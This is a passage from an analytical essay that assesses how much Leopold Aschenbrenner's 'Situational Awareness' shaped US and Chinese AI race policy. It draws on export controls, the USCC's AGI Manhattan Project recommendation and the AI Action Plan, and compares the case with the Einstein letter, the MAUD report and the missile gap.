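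The government was also acting, under presidents of both parties. In 2019 Mark Esper, Donald Trump's defence secretary, called on technology companies to work with the military on AI and warned of China's ambitions. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) treats Trump's American AI Initiative and the CHIPS and Science Act as parts of one effort to build up AI at home. The act, which subsidises American chip factories, passed with votes from both parties, and Joe Biden signed it in 2022.

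Congress had also created the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. The commission reported in 2021 that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended more federal money for research, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI, closer ties between the military and AI companies, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. So the advice that AI companies should work with the military had been public for at least three years when Aschenbrenner gave it.

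In October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Biden administration imposed broad controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Earlier restrictions had applied to particular Chinese firms. *Winning the Defining Contest* (Williams, 2025) dates the start of a new era of rivalry between the two countries to late 2022.

### Congress in 2023, and what "bipartisan" covers

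Both parties in Congress were hostile to China by 2023. That January the House of Representatives voted 365 to 65 to set up a committee on strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party. In July Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, which was selling services to the Pentagon, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI, and that the country that integrates new technology into war-fighting fastest "wins". The Pentagon's annual request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer.

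Wang was a contractor with something to sell, so his testimony is better evidence of what members of Congress were hearing than of what they believed. But cabinet members were just as blunt. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, said at a defence forum in 2023, "We cannot let China get these chips", according to Zero Shot Press' *The Geopolitical Chessboard*. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, warned the same year that rhetoric about the race had grown from "a sporadic talking point" into an increasingly institutionalised position, reinforced by legislation.

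Some of the most quotable statements about an AI race with China were made after the essay, so its defenders can't use them to show what politicians were saying before June 2024. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, for the claim that "America has to beat China in the AI race", and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, for a similar one. Both were speaking at a Senate hearing in May 2025, eleven months after the essay. Biden said in his farewell address in January 2025 that America rather than China must lead the world on AI.

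The earlier evidence still supports the premise that a race was already under way. Officials in both administrations agreed that the United States should stay ahead, and they wanted more money for AI, stronger links between industry and the military, and less Chinese access to important technology. There is much less public evidence that the two parties agreed AGI was near, or that the first country to build it would dominate the others for good. A senator could vote for new chip factories out of concern for jobs, or for chip supplies in a war over Taiwan, without having any opinion about AGI.

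The defence is therefore strong for general competition. The rivalry over chips, research and military AI was well established years before the essay, so Aschenbrenner could not have helped to start it. He was more like Tom arriving at the lake after Robinson had drowned, so this isn't strictly a case of overdetermination. He could have made the competition worse, but it had so many other sources, including a presidential administration's trade policy, that his contribution would be hard to detect.

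### The AGI race in Washington

The belief that AI could give one country lasting control is older than ChatGPT. According to *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for an advantage large enough to allow "complete world domination". Briefly's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?* describes an exercise that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, organised in 2022. Officials from several agencies considered how an AI arms race with China might go, from trade wars to real wars and "possibly even the arrival of AGI".

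Transformer reports that important members of the administration grew more worried about AGI after ChatGPT came out. Policy circles took up the ideas that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. These ideas imply that the United States must stop China from building it first, and chips were the obvious means. This is close to the case Aschenbrenner made publicly in June 2024.

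According to the same article, Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan helped establish the export controls. Matheny had studied existential risk at Oxford and worked at the commission on AI, and Chhabra and Buchanan both became technology advisers at the White House. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank with ties to some of these officials, received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. Open Philanthropy also funded RAND, another influential think tank, and is the main funder of Transformer itself. This fits sapphire's remark that the background work predated Aschenbrenner's involvement.

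It is less clear how much of the policy depended on beliefs about AGI. Transformer attributes the Biden administration's controls partly to fear of losing a race to AGI, but also reports that officials grew more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT. ChatGPT came out after the first sweeping controls, so those controls may not have depended on such beliefs. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the analyst Paul Triolo traces them largely to compute governance, the proposal to control AI development by restricting the hardware it needs, and to the policy of finding technologies that can serve as choke points, of which Sullivan was a leading advocate. Either idea would appeal to an official who expected AI to be about as important as electricity.

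Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (August 2024) describes how the leading laboratories and their investors had moved over the previous two years from promising benefits for all humanity to warning of a zero-sum contest between nations. Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, had written in June 2023 that "the single greatest risk of AI" was that China would achieve global dominance and the West would not. He was telling a large audience that the race would have a decisive winner a year before the essay appeared, although he was arguing against AI regulation and not for a government project.

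If the harm at issue is that the American government came to see AI as a race to AGI, the record supports the defence of Aschenbrenner, because officials with power over policy had reached something like his view without him. Some of what he said would probably have reached the public anyway. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a similar strategy for the democracies in an October 2024 essay and credited it to a RAND draft. A defender can reasonably see Amodei as a partial substitute for Aschenbrenner.

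However, by June 2024 the beliefs of Biden's officials had been enough for chip controls at most, and not for a government programme to build AGI, which is why Aschenbrenner thought he still had to argue for one. Those beliefs also could not be relied on to last, because an election could remove most of the people who held them. The officials were seven months from losing power, and their successors did not simply adopt their views. Sriram Krishnan, an adviser on AI in Trump's second administration, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction".

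Some of this belief was private, so a member of Congress or an investor who had never attended a meeting about decisive strategic advantage might have learned a lot from the essay, while an official who already feared a Chinese AGI would have learned nothing new on that point. The argument that other causes were enough without the essay is therefore stronger for the chip controls than for any wider public acceptance of an AGI race.

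### Whether China was racing to AGI

It is doubtful that the Chinese government had joined a race to AGI by June 2024, though the best evidence is from later. Transformer reports that China's AI+ Initiative, the fullest statement of its national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Its main purpose is to spread AI through existing industries, strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions AGI only in a commitment to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so even this commitment may be weaker than it sounds in English.

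These documents can't prove what China's leaders intended two years earlier, but there are signs of continuity. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Transformer that the AI+ plan closely matches how the Party imagined the technology six years before. If he is right, Chinese policy had much the same character when Aschenbrenner was writing. The 2017 goals, which included trillions of yuan in industrial output, are also consistent with this.

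Official texts alone cannot rule out a secret Chinese AGI programme. A government would be unlikely to announce one in a Five-Year Plan, and nobody could have learned of the original Manhattan Project from published documents. But a state effort to build AGI as American laboratories imagine it would need enormous numbers of chips in one place, which would be harder to conceal than a policy paper. Transformer reports no concerted move by the Chinese government to centralise its computing power. Not doing so would also be strange for a government that believed the winner would rule the world.

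The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, but their companies have spent far less than their American rivals. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock market launch, while Microsoft alone invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Some of China's most prominent scientists also doubt the American method of training ever larger language models. Zhu Songchun, who directs a Beijing institute devoted to general AI, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, argue that true AGI must have a body and act in the physical world.

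McGee, in *China's Robots vs. America's Chatbots*, describes the result as two different bets. American companies are investing heavily in a superintelligence that could tackle every problem, while Chinese companies are putting "good enough" AI into factories and hospitals. China could win the second contest and become much richer without entering the first. Some Americans would regard that as losing the AI race, which shows how easily people can confuse the two meanings of "race".

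On this evidence, the Chinese government had not started racing toward AGI, so the essay cannot be defended by saying that a two-sided AGI race was "already under way". A defender has to argue instead that leaps in AI capability would have brought China in anyway. Nothing in the record before June 2024 establishes that, and the cautious wording of 2026 counts mildly against it, since nearly two more years of rapid progress had not produced an open Chinese commitment to race.

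The same evidence also limits what critics can blame Aschenbrenner for. If China still isn't racing to AGI, nobody has yet caused a two-sided race, so critics can blame him at most for making one more likely, or for contributing to haste and secrecy on the American side alone. The first complaint depends on whether Chinese leaders listen to what Americans say. Palladium argues that they do, even when Americans are addressing only Washington. If Chinese leaders came to believe that falling behind would mean permanent subjugation, they would have good reason to try to catch up. Several Americans publicized that message before the essay, and more did afterwards.

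## What "Situational Awareness" can be shown to have changed

Race rhetoric existed before Aschenbrenner's essay, and some of Biden's officials already thought that the first country to build AGI would dominate the rest. Aschenbrenner combined three claims in a public text that a non-specialist could follow. He gave a dated path to AGI, said that a lead in superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and forecast that the American government would take charge of the work.

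*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) explains how Aschenbrenner reached his dates by counting orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases. The computing power used to train a model grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, and better algorithms contribute about as much again, for a combined tenfold gain each year. Aschenbrenner added the gains from methods such as getting models to reason step by step, and expected about five orders of magnitude between GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and 2027. He thought this would bring another leap as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Many people in AI already expected AGI soon, but few had published reasoning that an official could check with simple arithmetic.

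The forecast of a government project probably added most, and the military claim least, since Bostrom had published the idea of a decisive strategic advantage ten years earlier. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expected Washington to start asking, around 2026 or 2027, whether it needed "an AGI Manhattan Project". The leading laboratories would then merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would find trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site by 2028. He wrote that he had often raised the idea with friends in San Francisco over the past year, and that most had never considered it. This is hard to reconcile with the later claim that Silicon Valley had discussed such a project for years. Aschenbrenner had an interest in making his idea sound new, but the two accounts could both be true if only a small group had discussed it.

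### Who read it

The links between the essay and later events differ a lot in strength. A link is documented if a record or a participant confirms it, plausible if the timing and content fit but nobody has confirmed it, and unsupported if there is little evidence beyond the order of events.

The essay's reach among people who follow policy is well documented. Within three weeks Axios had summarised its forecasts, including the claim that superintelligence would be the country's "most important national defense project". Lawfare, a site about law and national security, published a reply. In September 2024 Ivanka Trump, Donald Trump's daughter, shared the essay on social media. *Panda vs. Eagle*, a newsletter post from the same week that mainly argued for cooperation with China, described the essay as having taken "the AI policy bubble by storm".

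Ivanka Trump's endorsement is documented, but the claim that it influenced her father's policies is unsupported. She held no office, he was still a candidate, and the accounts of her post don't mention him reading the essay. Some of his later appointees rejected the essay's central forecast. Krishnan, for example, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI.

The evidence about officials is more suggestive. According to Fortune, which spoke to more than a dozen people who knew Aschenbrenner, policymakers and national security officials eagerly shared the essay, but the magazine doesn't name any of them or link them to a decision. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, recalled thinking that "some general or national security person" would read it and conclude that the government had to act. He was making a prediction and did not claim to have met such a reader.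 It is plausible that the essay changed some officials' minds, but no public record identifies them.

An AI governance expert told Fortune that Aschenbrenner took "what was already common wisdom inside frontier AI labs" and packaged it well. A defender can cite this to show that the ideas were not new, but it counts against the essay's originality more than against its influence. The people who write defence budgets don't work inside AI labs, and an author who brings an idea from people who already believe it to people with the power to act on it has changed something.

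The essay's best-documented effect is on investment. Fortune describes the essay and Aschenbrenner's hedge fund, which takes money from wealthy clients and institutions, as reinforcing each other. The fund's backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and it grew to more than $1.5 billion. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025 and technology shares fell, a large fund reportedly kept its shares after an analyst said, "Leopold says it's fine."

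A former strategist in the effective altruism movement complained to Fortune that a fund of this size is "meaningfully providing capital" to the race. This is probably true only to a small degree. The fund mostly trades shares in listed companies, so its money usually goes to other shareholders, not to the companies. It helps a chipmaker or power company indirectly, by supporting its share price, which makes it cheaper for the company to raise money. The fund's $1.5 billion is also small compared with the hundreds of billions that the largest technology companies spend on data centres each year.

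### The commission's Manhattan Project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI in November 2024, is the strongest candidate for a link between "Situational Awareness" and government. In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of its annual report, the commission asked Congress to fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It also wanted the executive branch to have authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that puts defence orders ahead of others.

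This looks a lot like Aschenbrenner's forecast. He had guessed that the government would not literally nationalise the laboratories but would work with them much as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The commissioners also used the comparison he had used five months earlier, and they described the goal as a race. But their recommendation leaves out much of his advice, including locking down the laboratories against spies and using an American lead to buy time for safety.

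The commission was interested in the subject before the essay appeared. The commission says the chapter draws on a hearing it held in February 2024, consultations with experts, and open-source research. Jacob Helberg was one of the commissioners who led the hearing, according to the transcript, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024). He has also advised the head of the defence software company Palantir, and in November he told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI.

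However, the chapter's key findings on AI are about chips, cloud computing, models and data. None of them mentions AGI, so the recommendation uses the term without a finding to support it. This suggests that the commissioners got the idea more from their own reading and conversations than from the chapter's research. Aschenbrenner's essay was the best-known public case for such a project, so it is an obvious possible source, as are Helberg's contacts in Silicon Valley.

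The link is therefore plausible, but even an endnote naming Aschenbrenner would show only that someone on the staff had read him. A commissioner's account of where the idea came from would be better evidence. So would a draft of the recommendation from before June 2024, which would count against his influence.

Even if Aschenbrenner did inspire the recommendation, it may not have changed the race much. The commission advises Congress and cannot fund a government AGI project itself. Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) calls the annual report a roadmap for Congress, but Reuters reported that the commission gave no specific investment strategies. By May 2026, according to Dubach, Congress had not appropriated anything like the trillions that Aschenbrenner expected. The recommendation may have made the idea of a government AGI project more respectable, but that effect is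 hard to measure.

### The AI Action Plan

In the first line of its AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, the Trump administration declared that the United States was in a race for "global dominance" in AI, according to Transformer. Trump said in a speech quoted in *Please don't win the AI race* that America had started the AI race and was going to win it.

Dean Ball, who wrote most of the plan at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, does not mention Aschenbrenner's essay in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview he gave soon after leaving. He said the president's objective was to "achieve American AI dominance". He had done most of the research before he joined the government, and by late April the draft was about three-quarters of the way to its final form. The public sent in just over 10,000 comments, and he found some very useful, especially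 on power for data centres.

Ball's silence about the essay is weak evidence that it didn't influence him. The interviewer didn't ask about it, and anyone who followed AI policy closely in 2024 probably knew its argument. Some of the plan also overlaps with Aschenbrenner's advice. It calls for highly secure data centres for the military and the intelligence agencies, and for those agencies to monitor China's leading AI laboratories. But Statecraft's interviewer pointed out that the Biden administration had included data-centre security in its plans, so Ball didn't need the essay to get that idea.

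The bigger difference is what counts as winning. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said that victory means "the world runs on the American technology stack". That calls for selling American chips and software as widely as possible, whereas Aschenbrenner wanted to keep the most important technology under guard. The claim that his essay shaped the plan is unsupported, and the plan's goals are mild evidence against it.

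Aaronson had a subtler worry. He told Fortune that people who want to speed up AI at all costs would use the essay to support policies that Aschenbrenner might not want. Such use could be hard to trace, but most of those people already held their views before the essay. Andreessen, for example, had made his own case about China a year earlier.

### What did not follow

Dubach compared the essay's political forecasts with events up to May 2026.

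| What Aschenbrenner forecast or urged | What had happened by May 2026 |
|---|---|
| The leading laboratories merge into a national project | They were still separate companies, competing with each other |
| Congress provides trillions of dollars for chips and power | It had not done so |
| The democracies form a coalition to develop AGI | The United States was making deals with one country at a time |
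| The largest computing clusters stay out of Middle Eastern dictatorships | A site with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts was going up in the United Arab Emirates |
| The government treats advanced AI as a matter of national security | It had loosened its controls on chip exports |

The loosening of chip controls in 2025 suggests that the US government did not share the essay's view of the stakes. In May it scrapped a Biden-era rule on the worldwide export of AI chips, and in July it lifted a ban on selling China Nvidia's H20 chip. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, if the government received 25 per cent of the revenue. Aschenbrenner had doubted that chip controls alone would hold China back, arguing in *The Free World Must Prevail* that China could build good AI chips with the older manufacturing methods it already had. But a government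 that believed superintelligence would decide who ruled the world would be unlikely to let Nvidia sell its rival the means to build it.

The closest match to the project Aschenbrenner forecast is the Genesis Mission, which Trump set up by executive order in November 2025. The order invoked the Manhattan Project, but it directed the Department of Energy's laboratories to use AI in science and did not bring the AI companies under government control. Aschenbrenner's deadline of 2027 or 2028 has not passed, so this verdict is provisional. American policy might also have been looser still without his essay, but such an effect would be almost impossible to detect, and the critics mainly feared a government race that has not yet taken place in the form he described.

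After a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold talks on advanced AI, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Talks are much less than the safety treaty that Aschenbrenner called "fanciful", and rivals often talk while they race, as the superpowers did during the Cold War. But the agreement is some evidence that his essay and the other calls for a race have not made cooperation impossible.

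### Amodei as a substitute

The case that someone else would have written the essay depends largely on Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace", published in October 2024, four months after Aschenbrenner's essay. Amodei proposed an "entente strategy" in which a group of democracies would scale up AI quickly, keep important chips from their rivals, and gain military superiority. They would then offer the benefits of AI to countries that accepted their terms.

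Amodei's proposal has a lot in common with Aschenbrenner's plan to win a clear lead first and then offer other countries a share. Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, sooner than Aschenbrenner's date. As the head of a leading AI company, he also had Washington's attention. He may have been more persuasive than Aschenbrenner to officials who weren't yet convinced that the democracies should stay ahead.

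But most of Amodei's essay is about the good that AI could do in medicine, mental health and poor countries. It has no year-by-year calculation like Aschenbrenner's, and it doesn't forecast or urge a Manhattan Project. It came out less than six weeks before the commission's report, which left little time to influence the recommendations. If Aschenbrenner's essay did inspire the proposal for an AGI project, Amodei's probably would not have inspired it instead.

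We therefore need to estimate, for each part of the message, whether and when someone else would have published it. For the shared strategy, Aschenbrenner was at most about four months ahead. If harm is proportional to time, as in the earlier calculation, a four-month head start adds at most about a third of the harm of having the policy a year sooner. The true figure is probably much smaller, because one essay would rarely set the date of a policy. No comparable text forecast a government project in those months, so without Aschenbrenner that forecast could have appeared much later, or it might have stayed in private conversation.

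All this assumes that Amodei would have written the same essay without Aschenbrenner's. The RAND draft that Amodei credited suggests an independent source. But the two men's circles overlapped, and Amodei's chief of staff, Avital Balwit, had worked with Aschenbrenner at the FTX Future Fund, a charity. There is no evidence that Aschenbrenner's essay prompted Amodei's, but if it did, Amodei's was partly a result of it and can't fully count as its replacement.

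### Experiments on published opinion

Two large experiments count against the suggestion, sometimes made by defenders, that articles rarely change anyone's mind. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (2018), Coppock, Ekins and Kirby randomly assigned people to read one of five opinion pieces from major news outlets or none. The participants were 3,567 members of the public, recruited online, and 2,169 people in influential occupations, including journalists, think-tank scholars and congressional staff. Reading a piece moved people's views on its subject by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the researchers could still detect an effect a month later. Republicans and Democrats moved by similar amounts, and the influential group moved slightly less than the public.

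King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, studied public discussion instead of private opinion. They recruited 48 mostly small American media outlets and had small groups of them publish articles on the same broad policy area in randomly chosen weeks. Over the following week, Americans wrote about 13,000 more social media posts on that area than they otherwise would have. The increase was 62.7 per cent of a normal day's posts, or about 9 per cent of a normal week's.

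These are good experiments, but neither can show how Aschenbrenner's essay affected policy. Participants in the op-ed experiment read a short piece because researchers asked them to, then answered a survey that had no consequences for them. An official has to find time for 165 pages, hears from people who disagree, and needs superiors and Congress to agree before anything happens. A congressional aide whose opinion moves by half a point may still draft the same bill.

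The media experiment measured how much people talked, which is even further from a government decision. It also tested several outlets publishing together, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a single text. If anything, it is closer to the combined effect of the essay, the podcast, the news coverage and the famous people who shared it. Still, both experiments show that a confident claim that one more text could not have moved anybody is probably false.

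### Whether it roused China

In his review, the political writer Richard Hanania worried that Aschenbrenner's essay, though aimed at Washington, might turn China into the rival Aschenbrenner warned about. He thought that a China focused on AI would make things worse whether or not AI turned out to be easy to control. If it was hard to control, the United States could slow down alone only if China was not racing. If it was easy, the United States would have less need to hurry without a Chinese rival.

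The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had raised this problem with Aschenbrenner in an interview. According to Hanania, Aschenbrenner accepted that the trade-off was difficult and said he hoped more Americans than Chinese would read him. The exchange matters for blame because it shows that he knew of the risk while promoting the essay.

Hanania agreed that more Americans would read the essay but thought this missed the point. Even if Xi Jinping never read it, Chinese officials might copy American officials who came to treat AI as mainly a military matter. Hanania argued that governments often follow their peers instead of calculating what would make them strongest. His best example is genetic engineering. Some Americans warned that China would breed a generation of genetically enhanced children, but when the scientist He Jiankui created the first gene-edited babies, Western ethicists protested and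 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Hanania thinks China might have embraced the technology if Western governments had spent the previous twenty years calling it a matter of national security.

The argument is clever, but its example may not carry over to weapons. China built an atomic bomb in 1964 through its own national programme, for plain strategic reasons. If AI does bring a decisive military advantage, Chinese planners may work that out for themselves. Hanania would reply that even a short delay would have been valuable, because if superintelligence was only two or three years away, a China that recognised this late might not be able to catch up.

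There is some evidence that Chinese leaders respond to what the United States does. In March 2023 China's State Council argued that "containment" from abroad made it necessary to speed up the country's technological self-reliance, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. But this was more than a year before the essay, and it followed sweeping U.S. chip controls, a much stronger signal than one author could send.

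There is no evidence that "Situational Awareness" roused China. *Panda vs. Eagle* reported that advocates of AI safety seemed to be gaining ground in Beijing in the months after the essay appeared. A network of Chinese AI safety institutions launched that summer, and Xi raised the risks of AI at a July meeting of the Party's Central Committee. More recently, Transformer reports, China's main economic planning body compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet in the state newspaper. A government would not use those comparisons for a weapon that decides who rules the world. A secret programme could still exist, but the claim that Aschenbrenner's essay set one off is unsupported.

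The best evidence for Hanania's mechanism concerns the AI Action Plan. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. A Chinese participant complained there that its opening line about a race for global dominance made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, but it describes the kind of harm Hanania predicted. Aschenbrenner would share the blame if his essay had helped put that line in the plan, but Ball's account of how he wrote the plan gives no sign that it did.

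## Earlier warnings of an arms race and how much they mattered

No public record yet shows whether Aschenbrenner's essay changed an official's mind, but historians have had the files on two older warnings for decades. Albert Einstein sent President Roosevelt a letter about atomic bombs in 1939, and the Gaither report of 1957 fed American fears that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. People who worry about an AGI race often cite both, because in each case Americans hurried to beat a rival who turned out not to be racing.

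### The letter to Roosevelt

In July 1939 Leo Szilárd realised that uranium and graphite together would probably sustain a chain reaction. He recalled in *America 1938 through November 1940* that his first concern was to warn the Belgian government, which might otherwise let Germany have uranium from the Congo. He went to Einstein about this, and the two produced a letter to Roosevelt, dated 2 August. Einstein warned that a chain reaction could lead to extremely powerful bombs, but doubted that an aircraft could carry one (Library of Congress, 2020). He wanted the government to support research, as he believed Germany was doing, but didn't ask for a crash programme.

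War broke out in Europe before Alexander Sachs, an economist who advised Roosevelt, delivered the letter on 11 October. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), a history for the US Department of Energy, says Roosevelt was noncommittal at first and worried about the cost, but Sachs won him over at breakfast the next day. Roosevelt told his military adviser, "This requires action," according to the FDR Library's *Found in the Archives* (2011). In *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein* (1939), he wrote that he had set up a board to investigate uranium.

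The board, known as the Uranium Committee, did very little. Its first grant was $6,000, mainly for graphite. Szilárd had wanted only official recognition that would help him raise private funds, not government money. He recalled that nobody in the United States ran a chain-reaction experiment between June 1939 and April 1940. Early in 1940 he tried to pressure the government to act by submitting a paper on how to build a chain reaction. Einstein wrote that it would be published if the government wasn't interested. Officials asked Szilárd to hold the paper back.

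Szilárd then joined a technical subcommittee, whose chairman opened a meeting by announcing that the subcommittee was about to be dissolved. The chairman feared a congressional investigation if the government spent half a million dollars on the advice of recent immigrants and no chain reaction followed. According to Szilárd, the dissolution stopped uranium work in the United States for six months. A contract for $40,000 came only after Vannevar Bush, head of a new government committee on defence research, took over responsibility for uranium.

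### The report that did change the timetable

By the summer of 1941 Bush had two reviews of the uranium work from the National Academy of Sciences. The first gave 1945 as the earliest date for a bomb, and the second offered no prospect of immediate applications. A few days after the second, he received a draft from the MAUD Committee, a group of scientists the British government had asked to find out whether a bomb was possible.

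The MAUD Committee (1941) wrote that its members had started with "more skepticism than belief" but now thought that about 25 pounds of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs, would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. They estimated that a plant to make three bombs a month would cost about £5 million, and that the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. They warned that any considerable delay would put back the weapon by the same amount of time.

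Gosling credits this report with helping the American effort "turn the corner", because it gave Bush specific plans from scientists he trusted. Bush took the findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941, almost exactly two years after Sachs delivered Einstein's letter. Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible but to stop short of production. An American committee then broadly confirmed the British conclusions. Roosevelt gave his approval in January 1942, six weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

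The MAUD report clearly sped up the development of a weapon, though nobody can say by how much. The physicist Ernest Lawrence had been pressing Bush for faster work since early 1941, and Pearl Harbor would have added urgency anyway. The United States might well have built a bomb without the British report, but probably not by August 1945.

The history of the atomic bomb weakens the defense that Aschenbrenner's ideas weren't new. Two years before the MAUD report, Einstein had told Roosevelt that a bomb was conceivable. The British report still changed American policy because it estimated the bomb's size, its cost and when it could be ready. Aschenbrenner also added dates and numbers to an idea that was already in circulation. But he was a private author, whereas Vannevar Bush received his figures from an allied government's experts and had other scientists check them.

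### Whether the bomb needed the letter

In *A bomb without Einstein?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2014) doubts that much would have changed if Einstein had never signed the letter. Others had already told Roosevelt about the possibility of fission, the splitting of atoms that powers the bomb, so something like the Uranium Committee might have formed anyway. He is also unsure that the bomb programme needed the committee, which by early 1941 had failed to convince the government's scientific administrators that a bomb was worth building. He thinks the push to build one came from Britain.

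The official accounts give the letter more importance. The FDR Library says that the action Roosevelt demanded evolved into the Manhattan Project, and Gosling calls Roosevelt's approval of uranium research the first of many decisions that led there. Both are right about the order of events, but a first step can be unnecessary. Wellerstein addresses the counterfactual directly, though he admits that nobody can know what would have happened without one person.

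His view also fits what happened elsewhere. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) points out that all five major powers in the Second World War attempted to build the bomb, and two refugee physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, gave the British an independent warning. But the scale of these attempts varied widely. German scientists were little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning, and the Soviet Union didn't test one until 1949. So any country with good physicists was likely to begin research on fission, but unlikely to launch an enormous programme to finish a bomb during the war.

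The letter did lead to the creation of the Uranium Committee, but it may only have pre-empted a similar warning from Szilárd's fellow refugees Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner, who also thought it their duty to warn the Americans. The letter looks almost redundant as a cause of the Manhattan Project.

The best argument that the letter made the bomb come earlier concerns plutonium, which can fuel a bomb in place of uranium. The government's first grants supported Szilárd's work with Enrico Fermi on chain reactions, which became more valuable in 1941, when chemists found that a reactor could produce plutonium. If the grants sped up that work, the letter may have saved some time. But private foundations provided most of the money for uranium research in 1939 and 1940, and Szilárd's story of the six-month standstill suggests that official attention could also slow the research.

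Some people who use the case as a warning about AI make a much larger claim, that scientists as a group brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade through their advocacy and willingness to take part. They argue that in peacetime Washington would have struggled to justify a programme that cost 0.4 per cent of national income in its peak year. The decade is a guess, but the reasoning is plausible and compatible with Wellerstein's view. Removing Szilárd, Lawrence, Bush and the British might have changed a great deal even if removing one letter would have changed almost nothing.

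### What Einstein was blamed for

In 1946 Time magazine put Einstein on its cover in front of a mushroom cloud labelled with his equation, E=mc². The next year Newsweek called him the godfather of the atomic age, according to Popular Science's *Einstein’s letter to Japan about atomic bomb fails to sell at auction*. In 1952 Katsu Hara, the editor of the Japanese magazine Kaizō, asked him why he had cooperated in making the bomb when he knew how destructive it would be.

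In his answer, *On My Participation In The Atom Bomb Project*, Einstein (1952) stressed that his part "consisted in a single act", signing the letter. He also defended signing it, saying that he had known the danger to humanity but that the Germans might be working on the same problem with a good chance of success. "I did not see any other way out," he added, "although I always was a convinced pacifist."

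Einstein did not claim that the bomb would have come without him, although Wellerstein thinks he could have made that claim. He came closest when he wrote that nations which refuse to abolish war feel compelled to prepare the worst weapons, so fighting any particular weapon is hopeless. He added that nobody should let himself be forced to act against the goal of abolishing war, and he called this a harsh demand. By that standard, his reason for signing seems to explain his decision more than excuse it.

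Einstein also reportedly called the letter the one great mistake of his life. The remark dates from 1954, but its origin is uncertain. Popular Science places it in his diary, while The Jerusalem Post's *How Dr. Einstein learned to stop worrying and love the bomb* says he made it to an old friend. The defence website 19FortyFive quotes him telling Newsweek in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one. If these reports are right, he regretted having been wrong about Germany, and his regret had little to do with how much the letter had achieved.

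Much of the public blame on Einstein for the bomb rested on an exaggeration that suited the American government. Wellerstein writes that officials slipped his letter to Roosevelt into early copies of the Smyth Report, the government's published account of the bomb project. Einstein was a famous pacifist, so his signature made the bomb look necessary. Szilárd, who had sought him out and went on pressing officials for months, had far more to do with the outcome. Aschenbrenner's critics could make a similar mistake, since the best-known text in a debate isn't always the one that influenced the people in charge.

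### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October. On 7 November a panel led by Rowan Gaither, who had helped found RAND, gave President Eisenhower a secret report warning that the Soviets were pulling ahead in missiles. Newspapers soon learned of its contents. In the 1960 presidential campaign John F. Kennedy accused the Republicans of letting a missile gap open. Historians still can't tell how much he believed it and how much he was using it to win votes.

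The missile gap did not exist. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND, recalled that a secret estimate in 1961, made after American satellites had photographed Soviet territory, put the number of Soviet intercontinental missiles at four, all at one site. The United States had about forty. In his memoir, quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), Ellsberg wrote that he and his colleagues had believed they "were again in a desperate race with a powerful, totalitarian opponent".

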